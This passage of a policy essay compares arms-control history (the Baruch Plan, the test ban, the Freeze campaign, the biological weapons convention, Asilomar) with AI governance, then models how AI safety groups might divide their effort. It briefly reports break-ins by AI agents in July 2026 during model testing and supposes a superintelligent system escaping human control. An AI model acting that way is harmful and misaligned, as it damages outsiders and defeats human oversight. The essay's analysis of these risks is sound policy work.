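| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Radioactive fallout, especially in children, and the spread of nuclear weapons | The public, Kennedy, Khrushchev and 80 US senators | An end to American, British and Soviet tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests, existing weapons, France and China |
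| Nuclear Freeze campaign, 1980s | Annihilation | Most Americans and the House of Representatives | Perhaps some of the pressure behind the 1987 missile treaty | The freeze itself |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | The suffering that any nuclear explosion would cause | 122 governments | A complete ban for states that join | Every nuclear-armed state |
| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | National interest | Nixon and his senior officials | The end of the American programme | Most chemical weapons, and other countries' programmes |
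| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Revulsion at the weapons, and their low military value | Nearly all governments, at least on paper | A worldwide ban | Any way of checking compliance |
| Asilomar meeting, 1975 | Laboratory accidents | Molecular biologists and the agency that funded them | Safety rules for genetic engineering | Weapons and ethics |

### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear energy to a new United Nations commission. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead (Williams, 2005). The plan is the closest any government has come to what some AI safety advocates now want, which is international control of a technology before rivals race to develop it.

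Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the plan to a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts did not think inspections would be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

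Baruch made the proposal tougher. He wanted to end the great powers' veto on atomic matters and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, exposing Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up anything. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first destroying all their bombs within three months. The great powers would keep their veto, and each country would punish its own violators. Only the United States had bombs at the time. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

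Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because any of several causes would have been enough to cause it. The two governments distrusted each other and had clashing interests around the world. By mid-1946 the Americans had given up hope of agreement, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. Both continued their weapons programmes during the talks. Describing the danger better would not have solved any of these problems.

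The warnings of catastrophe did, however, help turn the extreme idea of international control into the official policy of the United States, then the only country with the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also credit the scientists who campaigned for it and the recent war, which had made people doubt ordinary politics. But a government that fears annihilation may decide that it needs the weapon too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

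### Strontium-90 and the test ban

The next campaign began with a harm that was already happening. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive (2003). One American test in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member.

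Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. By 1959 it was showing up in American wheat and milk, and a group of scientists and residents in St Louis had begun collecting baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children had absorbed. Mangano (2011) reports in *Incisors in the heartland* that the survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth by 1970.

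Mangano, who supports a complete ban on nuclear tests, writes that St Louis children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That figure cannot have influenced the treaty, because babies born in 1963 had not yet lost any teeth when it passed. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that in 1963, before the treaty passed, the survey announced a thirtyfold increase since 1951. Eric Reiss, one of the St Louis doctors, also presented results to the Senate. The survey measured exposure rather than illness, and nobody could say which children would get cancer. Later estimates put American cancer deaths from fallout at roughly 11,000 to 15,000.

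Campaigners appealed skilfully to fears for children. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes an advertisement by the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in which the country's most famous baby doctor frowned at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". The nuclear powers paused their tests in late 1958, and a year later 77 per cent of Americans wanted the pause to continue.

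Fallout was only one of the reasons for the treaty. The National Security Archive considers the spread of nuclear weapons one of President Kennedy's central motives, and he was especially worried about China. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also made both sides more eager for progress. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, gave four reasons to support it. Fallout came second, after better relations with the Soviet Union and before the spread of weapons and the arms race. But he returned to children at the end, saying they "have no lobby here in Washington".

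Verification did more than public fear to determine what the treaty covered. Both sides had been negotiating a ban on all tests. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air, but an underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. They first asked for 20 inspections a year and later considered eight to ten enough. Kennedy would have considered five or six, but Khrushchev offered only two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

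Once negotiators left out underground tests, they no longer needed inspectors and finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy told Americans that the treaty prohibited only tests "that we ourselves can police". The exception also satisfied the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing and whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. By coincidence, the tests that most frightened parents were also the ones governments could detect from abroad and generals were willing to give up.

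### What happened after the treaty

The treaty was a success for public health but did much less about nuclear war. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period included a pause of almost three years. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that the treaty did little to limit their arms race but thinks it slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive.

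Even the protection from fallout was incomplete. France and China did not sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) shows a cloud of radioactive dust that rose 8,000 feet after an American underground test in 1970.

The movement against nuclear weapons collapsed within months. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and the issue soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems.

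Boyer gives several reasons:

- The treaty and later agreements made the danger seem smaller. Relations between the superpowers had also improved, so some of the relief was justified.
- People no longer saw mushroom clouds on the news or read about radioactive milk.
- Officials promised cheap electricity and medical wonders from the "peaceful atom".
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that the weapons existed only to prevent their own use.
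- The Vietnam War took over. In 1969, 63 per cent of Americans named it among the country's most important problems, compared with 2 per cent for nuclear war.

The last reason affected organisations as well as the public. SANE decided in 1966 to give most of its attention to Vietnam until the war ended, and later removed "Nuclear" from its name. Young radicals who went to organise in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared far more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

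Boyer's history partly supports the argument that narrow fixes use up the demand for stronger rules. The Student Peace Union fell apart almost a year before the big escalation in Vietnam, so the war cannot explain the whole decline. The treaty cannot explain all of it either, because the fall from 64 to 16 per cent is measured from a poll taken four years before the treaty, and fear would probably have eased anyway after the Cuban crisis.

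Diplomats also continued without much public pressure, completing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and the first Soviet-American limits on missiles in 1972. Boyer thinks these agreements achieved little, because both countries kept building better weapons. Public interest revived in the late 1970s, after a lapse of about fifteen years. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the revival partly to fear of contamination from nuclear power plants, so another everyday harm helped draw attention back to the danger of annihilation.

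### Fear of annihilation in the 1980s

Randall Forsberg was working as a typist at a peace research institute when she learned that talks on a complete test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets on three. She wondered why nobody had agreed on five. In 1980 she wrote the founding statement of the Nuclear Freeze campaign. Unlike the fallout campaign, it called for a halt to the arms race itself, asking both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

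Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, notes that up to eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze by 1982, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York that June. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze in October.

Three weeks after the Senate vote, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. The executive behind it got the idea from a thriller about an accident at a power plant. Freeze groups organised viewing parties, hoping to win converts, and conservatives predicted panic, but there were few converts and little panic. A poll by George Washington University found that support for the freeze movement had not changed, and another found that slightly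 more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies after the film. Support for a freeze was already so high that it had little room to rise.

Attention to nuclear war did increase. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. But they also felt less able to make a difference and less hopeful about surviving. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the film. The arrival of new American missiles in West Germany that same week may also have contributed. The survey recorded people's intentions, and some may not have acted on them.

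Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success that changed both opinion and policy. The surveys suggest that it drew attention to the subject without changing what people wanted the government to do. The film also came after the expectation of nuclear war had peaked, which Powell, in a master's thesis on nuclear fear, dates to 1982.

The film's effect on Reagan is harder to judge. He saw it a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film helped shift his Cold War strategy. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy, because Reagan went ahead with missile defence research and the new missiles in Europe.

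In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had first proposed giving up most of these missiles in November 1981, two years before the film. Crowds in Western Europe were protesting against the missiles at the time, so public pressure may have encouraged the offer. But the Soviets did not accept a similar deal until Gorbachev was in power, and American films and marches do not explain his rise.

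Historians disagree about the Freeze campaign's part in this. Reagan's staff took it seriously enough to work out how to defeat it and borrow its message, but some of his biographers give the movement little credit and say he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. The treaty was very different from a freeze. It removed a small part of the two arsenals and left both countries free to test and build other weapons. But it did allow inspectors into military sites, and Soviet leaders had refused to accept inspections on the necessary scale in 1963.

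### A ban that the nuclear powers ignore

After 2010 the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons tried to make progress without the nuclear powers. It worked with the Red Cross and sympathetic governments to shift debate from military strategy to human suffering. At three conferences in 2013 and 2014, doctors and survivors described what a single bomb would do to a city, and relief agencies said they could not cope with the casualties. The focus on suffering gave every country a reason to take part, since fallout and famine could cross any border.

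In July 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty that completely bans nuclear weapons, and the campaign for the treaty won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. More than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has, and most allies of nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations.

The campaign followed the landmine treaty's example and went ahead without the major powers, but its opponents had a stronger reason to resist. An army can replace mines with other weapons, whereas the nuclear powers believe their security depends on deterrence. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons shameful and discourage banks from financing them. That could take decades, and no government has yet given up a warhead because of the treaty.

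A ban on superintelligence signed only by countries without frontier developers would have the same weakness. But some of those countries would have more leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips, and could restrict sales to developers that ignored the ban. Nuclear-armed states depend much less on supplies from countries that oppose their weapons.

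### Biological weapons and the inside game

The United States gave up biological weapons without a mass movement specifically against them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited the army's research centre at Fort Detrick in 1963 as a government adviser, and an officer told him that biological weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded that a rich country should therefore oppose them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, he reasoned, so developing biological ones would only show poorer enemies how to kill on the same scale.

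He made this case for years, organising a petition signed by thousands of scientists and sending papers to officials. His opportunity came in 1969, when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons that year. On November 25, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", Nixon renounced biological warfare, limited research to defence and ordered the disposal of existing stocks.

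Meselson was one of several influences. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, also wanted changes, and military planners doubted the weapons would be reliable in battle. Nixon wanted good publicity while critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968, thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the accident brought scrutiny to biological as well as chemical weapons. Public concern helped start the review, and the argument about national interest then gave officials a reason to end a programme that most of them did not much value.

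The American decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, so a cheater would not gain much.

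The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, secretly expanded its programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Former members of the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

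Meselson at first found the meat explanation plausible. In the early 1990s he led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. His earlier mistake is awkward for anyone who relies on respected insiders, because he had done so much to end the American programme and still misjudged the Soviet one. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators, and the convention still has no inspections.

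Meselson's success is the best precedent here for changing policy through access to officials, but the conditions were unusually favorable. He was asking a government to give up something it owned and barely wanted. Nixon could do so without a new law, and no company stood to lose a major market.

### What Asilomar left off its agenda

Molecular biologists faced a similar question in the early 1970s, when they learned to move genes between species. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments until they could judge the risks. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February.

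Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart under precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. A university that broke them could lose its NIH grants. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply.

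The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made it much easier to agree in less than four days, since scientists could discuss how bacteria escape without first settling what they thought about war or human nature. But other people still cared who made such decisions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, temporarily stopped some of the experiments while residents considered the risks. Leaving out weapons had a more serious consequence, because the Soviet weapons programme later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

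The Future of Life Institute deliberately recalled this meeting when it brought AI researchers to Asilomar in January 2017. The 23 principles from the 2017 meeting covered more than the 1975 agenda, including avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons and developing superintelligence only for the common good. They had less force because no agency funded most of the leading AI laboratories, so none could withhold grants from a company that broke the principles.

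### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe put this first among the differences between the two technologies. Kennedy and Khrushchev could stop tests by giving orders to their own officials, but a president who wants to stop a training run has to regulate a company with lawyers, investors and a lobbying budget. Companies are easier to control than a foreign army in one respect, because a court can order them to hand over documents.

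AI is also far more useful. The United States hoped for cheap atomic electricity when it proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, but no business depended on it yet. A freeze on warheads took nothing away from ordinary people, whereas a strict limit on AI could deprive them of better medical research or tools for their work, and governments of economic growth. Negotiators also cannot easily separate the dangerous uses of AI from the rest. They could ban anthrax bombs and still allow vaccines, but the same AI model might help to design either.

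Violations are harder to see with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect, but a developer can train or modify a model inside an ordinary data centre. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where the same fermentation tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon. But large training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so some advocates hope that inspectors could count chips as they count uranium. Better algorithms could undermine both that check and the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

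AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. People in 1946 knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe accident risks from AI as subtle, dependent on theory or "fantastic seeming". The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 killed nobody. Still, a disaster is neither sufficient nor necessary for action. The Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima, and Nixon gave up biological weapons without having seen a biological attack on a modern city.

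The incentive to keep building may be stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack, additional ones add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a government might always expect an advantage from a better system. In 2021, they thought that today's powers had less directly opposed interests than the Cold War rivals and knew more about each other. That knowledge still helps anyone who wants an agreement, but the claim about interests looks less certain now.

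### The lessons that people in the AI debate draw

People who want a ban on superintelligence can take some encouragement from 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is disruptive enough and politics is in crisis. They add that such support can be brief and cynical, and that experts need political skill as well as technical knowledge. Advocates who accept this would prepare a detailed plan in advance and expect only a short time to get it adopted.

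ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and suggests designing agreements that make it easier to do so. It finds more hope in the missile talks that began in 1969, because they showed that bitter rivals could cooperate on a matter of survival. But the talks are a weak precedent for halting AI development. The 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union responded by improving what the missiles carried. A single American missile could hold up to 16 warheads.

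Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly over superintelligence. The nuclear record mostly supports this. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments created the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and then accepted a series of partial limits. These measures probably kept some countries from getting the bomb, but they did not stop those that already had it from building thousands more. If a single superintelligent system could escape human control, slowing the technology's spread to other countries would not be enough.

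The closest precedent for the child-safety route is the campaign against nuclear fallout, in which fear for children led to a treaty between nuclear powers. Protecting children from strontium-90 meant stopping the weapons tests that produced it, which was what the campaigners wanted. A company, however, can fix a chatbot that harms teenagers without slowing its work on more dangerous models.

The break-ins of July 2026 are a closer match for fallout, because they were a side effect of testing advanced models and they harmed outsiders. The obvious remedy is to make developers isolate their tests from the internet, which would protect outsiders and be worth doing. But it could also resemble moving nuclear tests underground, with companies still developing more capable models and the public hearing much less about it.

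## Specialise, combine or spread the bets

A safety group setting its budget has to judge how bad each risk is, how far extra effort would reduce it, and whether work on one agenda helps or hurts the others. The arguments over displacement, credibility and coalitions are about the third question. Funders influenced by effective altruism have a standard test for the first two, but it works poorly for the third.

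### The importance, tractability and neglectedness test

The test comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose research arm later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. In 2012 GiveWell complained that most foundations picked their causes "from the heart" and only then became methodical. A year later, GiveWell (2013) was looking for problems with unusually little philanthropic funding for their importance and tractability. In 2014 Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, turned this into three questions about political causes:

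- Importance: how much good would a small, medium or large victory do?
- Tractability: what are the prospects of winning one?
- Crowdedness, which later versions call neglectedness: how much existing advocacy already has similar goals, and does it leave gaps?

Owen Cotton-Barratt later developed a numerical version, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains how to use it. In an invented example, solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, people now spend $50 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 5 per cent of it. The extra $50 million would then do 50 units of good, or one unit per million dollars.

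Neglectedness matters because people usually fund the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. If that were all the money in the field and nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would now do about a sixth as much good. But other things did change, including the July break-ins, which probably made regulation more tractable.

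The result also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health as a whole. An advocate could make the near-term agenda look stronger by scoring only the problem of chatbots and teenage suicide, or weaker by including every harm from AI now in use.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* now puts more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become achievable by its fifth. This change favours the extinction agenda, because its strongest demands look the hardest to win.

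The bigger problem is that the test normally scores each cause alone. A child-safety campaign might persuade legislators to regulate frontier developers, but only if somebody has a bill ready, so the campaign's value depends on what other groups are doing. 80,000 Hours says a score for scale should ideally include effects on other problems, but offers no method for estimating them.

*When causes multiply* proposes multiplying the values of some causes together, so that progress on one makes the others worth more. A commenter called Carl replied that this rarely matters for large causes. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent would be an enormous achievement, but would raise the value of saving lives from malaria by only a fraction of a per cent. He expected stronger links inside a community, where work on one cause produces knowledge or reputation that helps with another. AI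 safety advocates are in that position because they share donors, staff and a reputation with the same legislators.

### A worked example

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how such a link can change a budget.

An advocate has ten units of effort to divide among extinction (*e*), near-term harms (*n*) and military uses (*m*). The total benefit is:

3(1 + *kn*)√*e* + 2√*n* + √*m*

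The square roots make each extra unit of effort on an agenda less useful than the one before. The weights 3, 2 and 1 rank the agendas, with extinction first. The number *k* is the effect of near-term work on the value of extinction work. If *k* is 0.1, each unit of near-term work makes all the extinction work 10 per cent more valuable, perhaps by winning allies, and if *k* is −0.1, each unit makes it 10 per cent less valuable, perhaps by damaging the group's credibility.

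First suppose there is no link, so *k* is zero. At the best split, a little more effort adds the same benefit wherever it goes, because otherwise the advocate could gain by moving some. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes Open Philanthropy's aim in much the same way. Extra effort adds benefit at a rate of 3/(2√*e*) for extinction, 2/(2√*n*) for near-term harms and 1/(2√*m*) for military uses. These rates are equal when √*e*, √*n* and √*m* are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, so effort is split 9 to 4 to 1. Extinction gets nine-fourteenths of the ten units, or about 6.43.

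With a link, the rate for extinction becomes 3(1 + *kn*)/(2√*e*), and the rate for near-term work rises by 3*k*√*e*. The same rule gives the best split, though finding it takes some trial and error.

| Link | Extinction | Near-term harms | Military uses | Rate of gain from a little more effort | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0) | 6.43 | 2.86 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 11.8 |
| Near-term work helps (*k* = 0.1) | 4.53 | 5.25 | 0.22 | 1.07 | 14.8 |
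| Near-term work hurts (*k* = −0.1) | 8.41 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 0.49 | 10.7 |

In the second row, a little more near-term work adds about 0.44 directly and 0.64 through the link. The total of 1.08 matches the gain from extinction or military work, apart from rounding. In the third row, a little more near-term work adds 1.36 directly but takes away 0.87 through the link, leaving 0.49.

The advocate thinks extinction matters most in all three cases, but near-term work gets anywhere from a twentieth to more than half of the budget. Reversing the sign of the link moves 4.7 units into or out of near-term harms, while swapping the weights for extinction and near-term harms, with no link, moves only 3.6. So two advocates who rank the risks identically can disagree more about the budget than two who rank them in opposite orders. This depends on the strength of the link. If *k* were 0.05 or −0.05, reversing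 the sign would move 3.3 units, slightly less than swapping the weights.

Even when near-term work makes work on extinction more effective, work on extinction still gets 4.5 units, because the boost achieves nothing if nobody does that work. For example, groups that hope concern about chatbots will lead people to worry about superintelligence still need someone to draft the law on superintelligence.

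An advocate who assumes the link is helpful when it is harmful loses about 25 per cent of the achievable benefit, and one who makes the opposite mistake loses about 21 per cent. An advocate who uses the no-link split loses only 5 per cent if the link helps and 10 per cent if it hurts. The no-link split is also the best choice for someone who thinks 0.1 and −0.1 equally likely, because the two effects cancel out on average.

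Near-term campaigns will differ in their link to extinction work. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT's harm to users became a way to seek limits on frontier development, which suggests a positive link, while age checks probably do little for or against extinction work. Leicht fears that popular protest has a negative link, because officials may associate serious organisations with people they regard as cranks. The model also includes no link for military work, although a group that loses support in the Pentagon over autonomous weapons might find its other work harder.

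### How much time is left

In the model, all work takes effect at once, but alliances with unions or churches can take years to produce a law. Suppose *k* is 0.1 if the allies win in time and zero if dangerous systems arrive first. If the two outcomes are equally likely, *k* averages 0.05, and the best amount of near-term work falls from 5.25 units to 4.49. With almost no chance of winning in time, it falls to about 2.86, the same as with no link.

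*The bottleneck is political will not research* says catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away and that Anthropic's Fable 5 model opened "a brief window of attention" among policymakers. Its author runs a think tank that does policy advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. If the forecast is right, the case is strongest for work that can use the attention immediately, such as briefing legislators on an existing bill.

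Short timelines count against slow research too. A programme that recruits students now may produce its first experienced researchers after the important decisions have been made. Short timelines also weaken Coefficient Giving's lesson about patience. The funder's early support for campaigners who wanted more housing eventually led to new laws in New York and California, but those campaigners had time to wait.

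When someone expects dangerous AI systems to arrive also affects whether they should turn down a law in the hope of a better one, as some safety groups may have done with the June 2026 draft on frontier AI. Someone who expects such systems in 2028 should settle for a weaker law than someone who expects them in 2040, because a stronger law may come too late to help.

Forecasts change often, and an organisation that reorganised after each one would get little done. Gavin and Jan, in *We can do better than argmax*, say they have seen people lose years by switching between causes whose estimated value was nearly the same. A safer response to a new forecast is to change what the next recruit works on and leave existing teams as they are.

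### One organisation or many

An organisation that covers all three agendas can use its work on one to help another. For example, when a senator trusts its lobbyist on chatbots, a colleague can bring up the frontier bill. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to this arrangement. But an embarrassment in one programme also affects the rest.

Many safety groups try to report what experts agree on, research policy, lobby officials and campaign in public under one name. Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025) argues that these jobs interfere with each other. Opponents use a group's contested demands to make its scientists look biased, and an official just targeted by an angry protest will not want its organisers on an advisory panel.

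Leicht wanted more specialised organisations, divided by subject, method and political leaning. A group that has spent years warning about one danger, such as cyberattacks by AI agents, becomes the first one officials call when it happens. A specialised group can also take risks without other groups sharing the consequences. After some groups campaigned hard for California's SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it, he says, most safety organisations suffered because outsiders saw them as a single movement.

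He compares this with the climate movement, where groups with a distinct focus escaped much of the backlash against Extinction Rebellion's protests. He also calls those protests "provably counterproductive", which is too strong given the evidence from the British motorway protests.

Separate names don't help if outsiders see one movement. According to Transformer, the man linked to the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but an opponent could still use the connection against a group that only lobbies for audits, especially if that group shared funders with PauseAI.

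Specialists also have little reason to consider their effects on each other. A child-safety group will probably accept a narrow fix that protects children, even if it weakens the demand for frontier rules. If each specialist counts only its own results, the field will do too little near-term work when that work helps the push for frontier rules, and too much when it hurts it. Someone with a wider view, most likely a funder, has to correct for that.

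### Leicht's proposal for many political bets

In July 2026 Leicht took the argument for variety further. He expected employees of frontier AI companies to become rich when those companies went public, and many of them to spend money on politics. Only a few safety organisations could use that money, and most of those organisations followed the same strategy. He proposed "a roster of uncorrelated bets", meaning groups with different allies, messages and policies, so that one failure would not make the others fail.

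One reason to spread the bets is that nobody knows who will control AI policy after the next elections. A Republican who would listen to a case based on national security may avoid a donor with Democratic ties, while a left-wing populist may refuse to meet anyone connected to an AI company. A large, visible fund also attracts opposition. Leicht points to the New York primary in which both AI networks spent heavily and the early favourite still won. He also thinks no safety policy is clearly the best, so uniting behind one would bet everything on an idea that could pass Congress and still fail to make AI safe.

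Gavin and Jan give a more general argument for variety. A single donor with a little money can reasonably give it all to the best option, but a community that does so will run into diminishing returns and learn nothing about the alternatives. They compare the decision to choosing a restaurant. Someone who is unsure might go to the apparent best about 70 per cent of the time, the second best 20 per cent and the third 5 per cent, then experiment less as they learn more. The top option on any list of uncertain estimates is also likely to be overrated, since an error in its favour may have put it there.

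How much independence helps depends on what counts as success. If ten groups each have an independent 30 per cent chance of winning over one important politician, at least one succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, the figure is 30 per cent. Passing a law, however, takes many supporters at once. If a bill needs two political camps and each is 50 per cent likely to agree, two independent campaigns win both a quarter of the time, while one campaign that wins both or neither succeeds half the time. Leicht counters that a bill needing 60 votes in the Senate has to attract people who would never accept the same message, so the single campaign may not be possible.

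### The case for consolidation

Leicht fairly summarises the opposing case, which is that Democrats will lead technology regulation and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups, the industry and public opinion all at once. On this view, donors should support one coalition with one strategy, or spend their money on mosquito nets instead.

One large fund may also achieve more than many small ones. Before the 2026 campaign, Eth predicted in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that, unless something changed, the AI industry would dominate politics as the cryptocurrency industry had. He thought Public First was well placed to counter it because it planned to spend $50 million to $100 million under two former members of Congress, one from each party. Ten small funds might not reassure a legislator who is afraid of the industry's money. 80,000 Hours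 thinks returns usually diminish across a whole problem but are more likely to increase within an organisation. A group that can't afford a lawyer or a single advertisement may achieve almost nothing until it grows.

Leicht replies that once a group has found a message that works and a few politicians to champion it, more money mostly goes into expensive contests that are hard to win. November's results partly support him. White reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won anyway. The industry's main super PAC spent $154.5 million, about half of it supporting losing candidates. In competitive primaries, however, $30.8 million of the industry's $48.5 million went to the winning side, so concentrated spending may still work where voters know less about the candidates. Election results also don't capture all of the industry's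 influence, since White notes that much of its power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it.

Public First is already something of a compromise, since Stan reports that it and the other AI network each run a separate arm for each party. A Republican can therefore take money from a Republican committee, but an opponent can still trace both arms to the same network and to Anthropic's donation. Leicht wants groups that really disagree with each other, and a parent organisation is unlikely to tolerate that.

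The best arrangement depends partly on the size of the budget. A group with six employees would do better to learn one agenda well than to put two people on each of three. 80,000 Hours similarly advises individuals to focus on one or two problems while a large community spreads out. A funder the size of Coefficient Giving can support several specialist groups, each large enough to be useful, and watch how they affect one another. It can also support groups that stay outside the main alliance, where other members might take over their demands.

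Leicht's plan has drawbacks that money alone won't remove. Safety groups would sometimes oppose each other's bills in public, and opportunists would try to get money from inexperienced donors. Respected political operatives are scarce, and he says the good ones will not let safety funders dictate their tactics. New groups also need time to test messages and earn trust in Washington, so he wants donors to announce what they would support before they have the money. If dangerous systems arrive within a year or two, most of these groups will not be ready, and the field will have to rely on the few organisations that officials already know.
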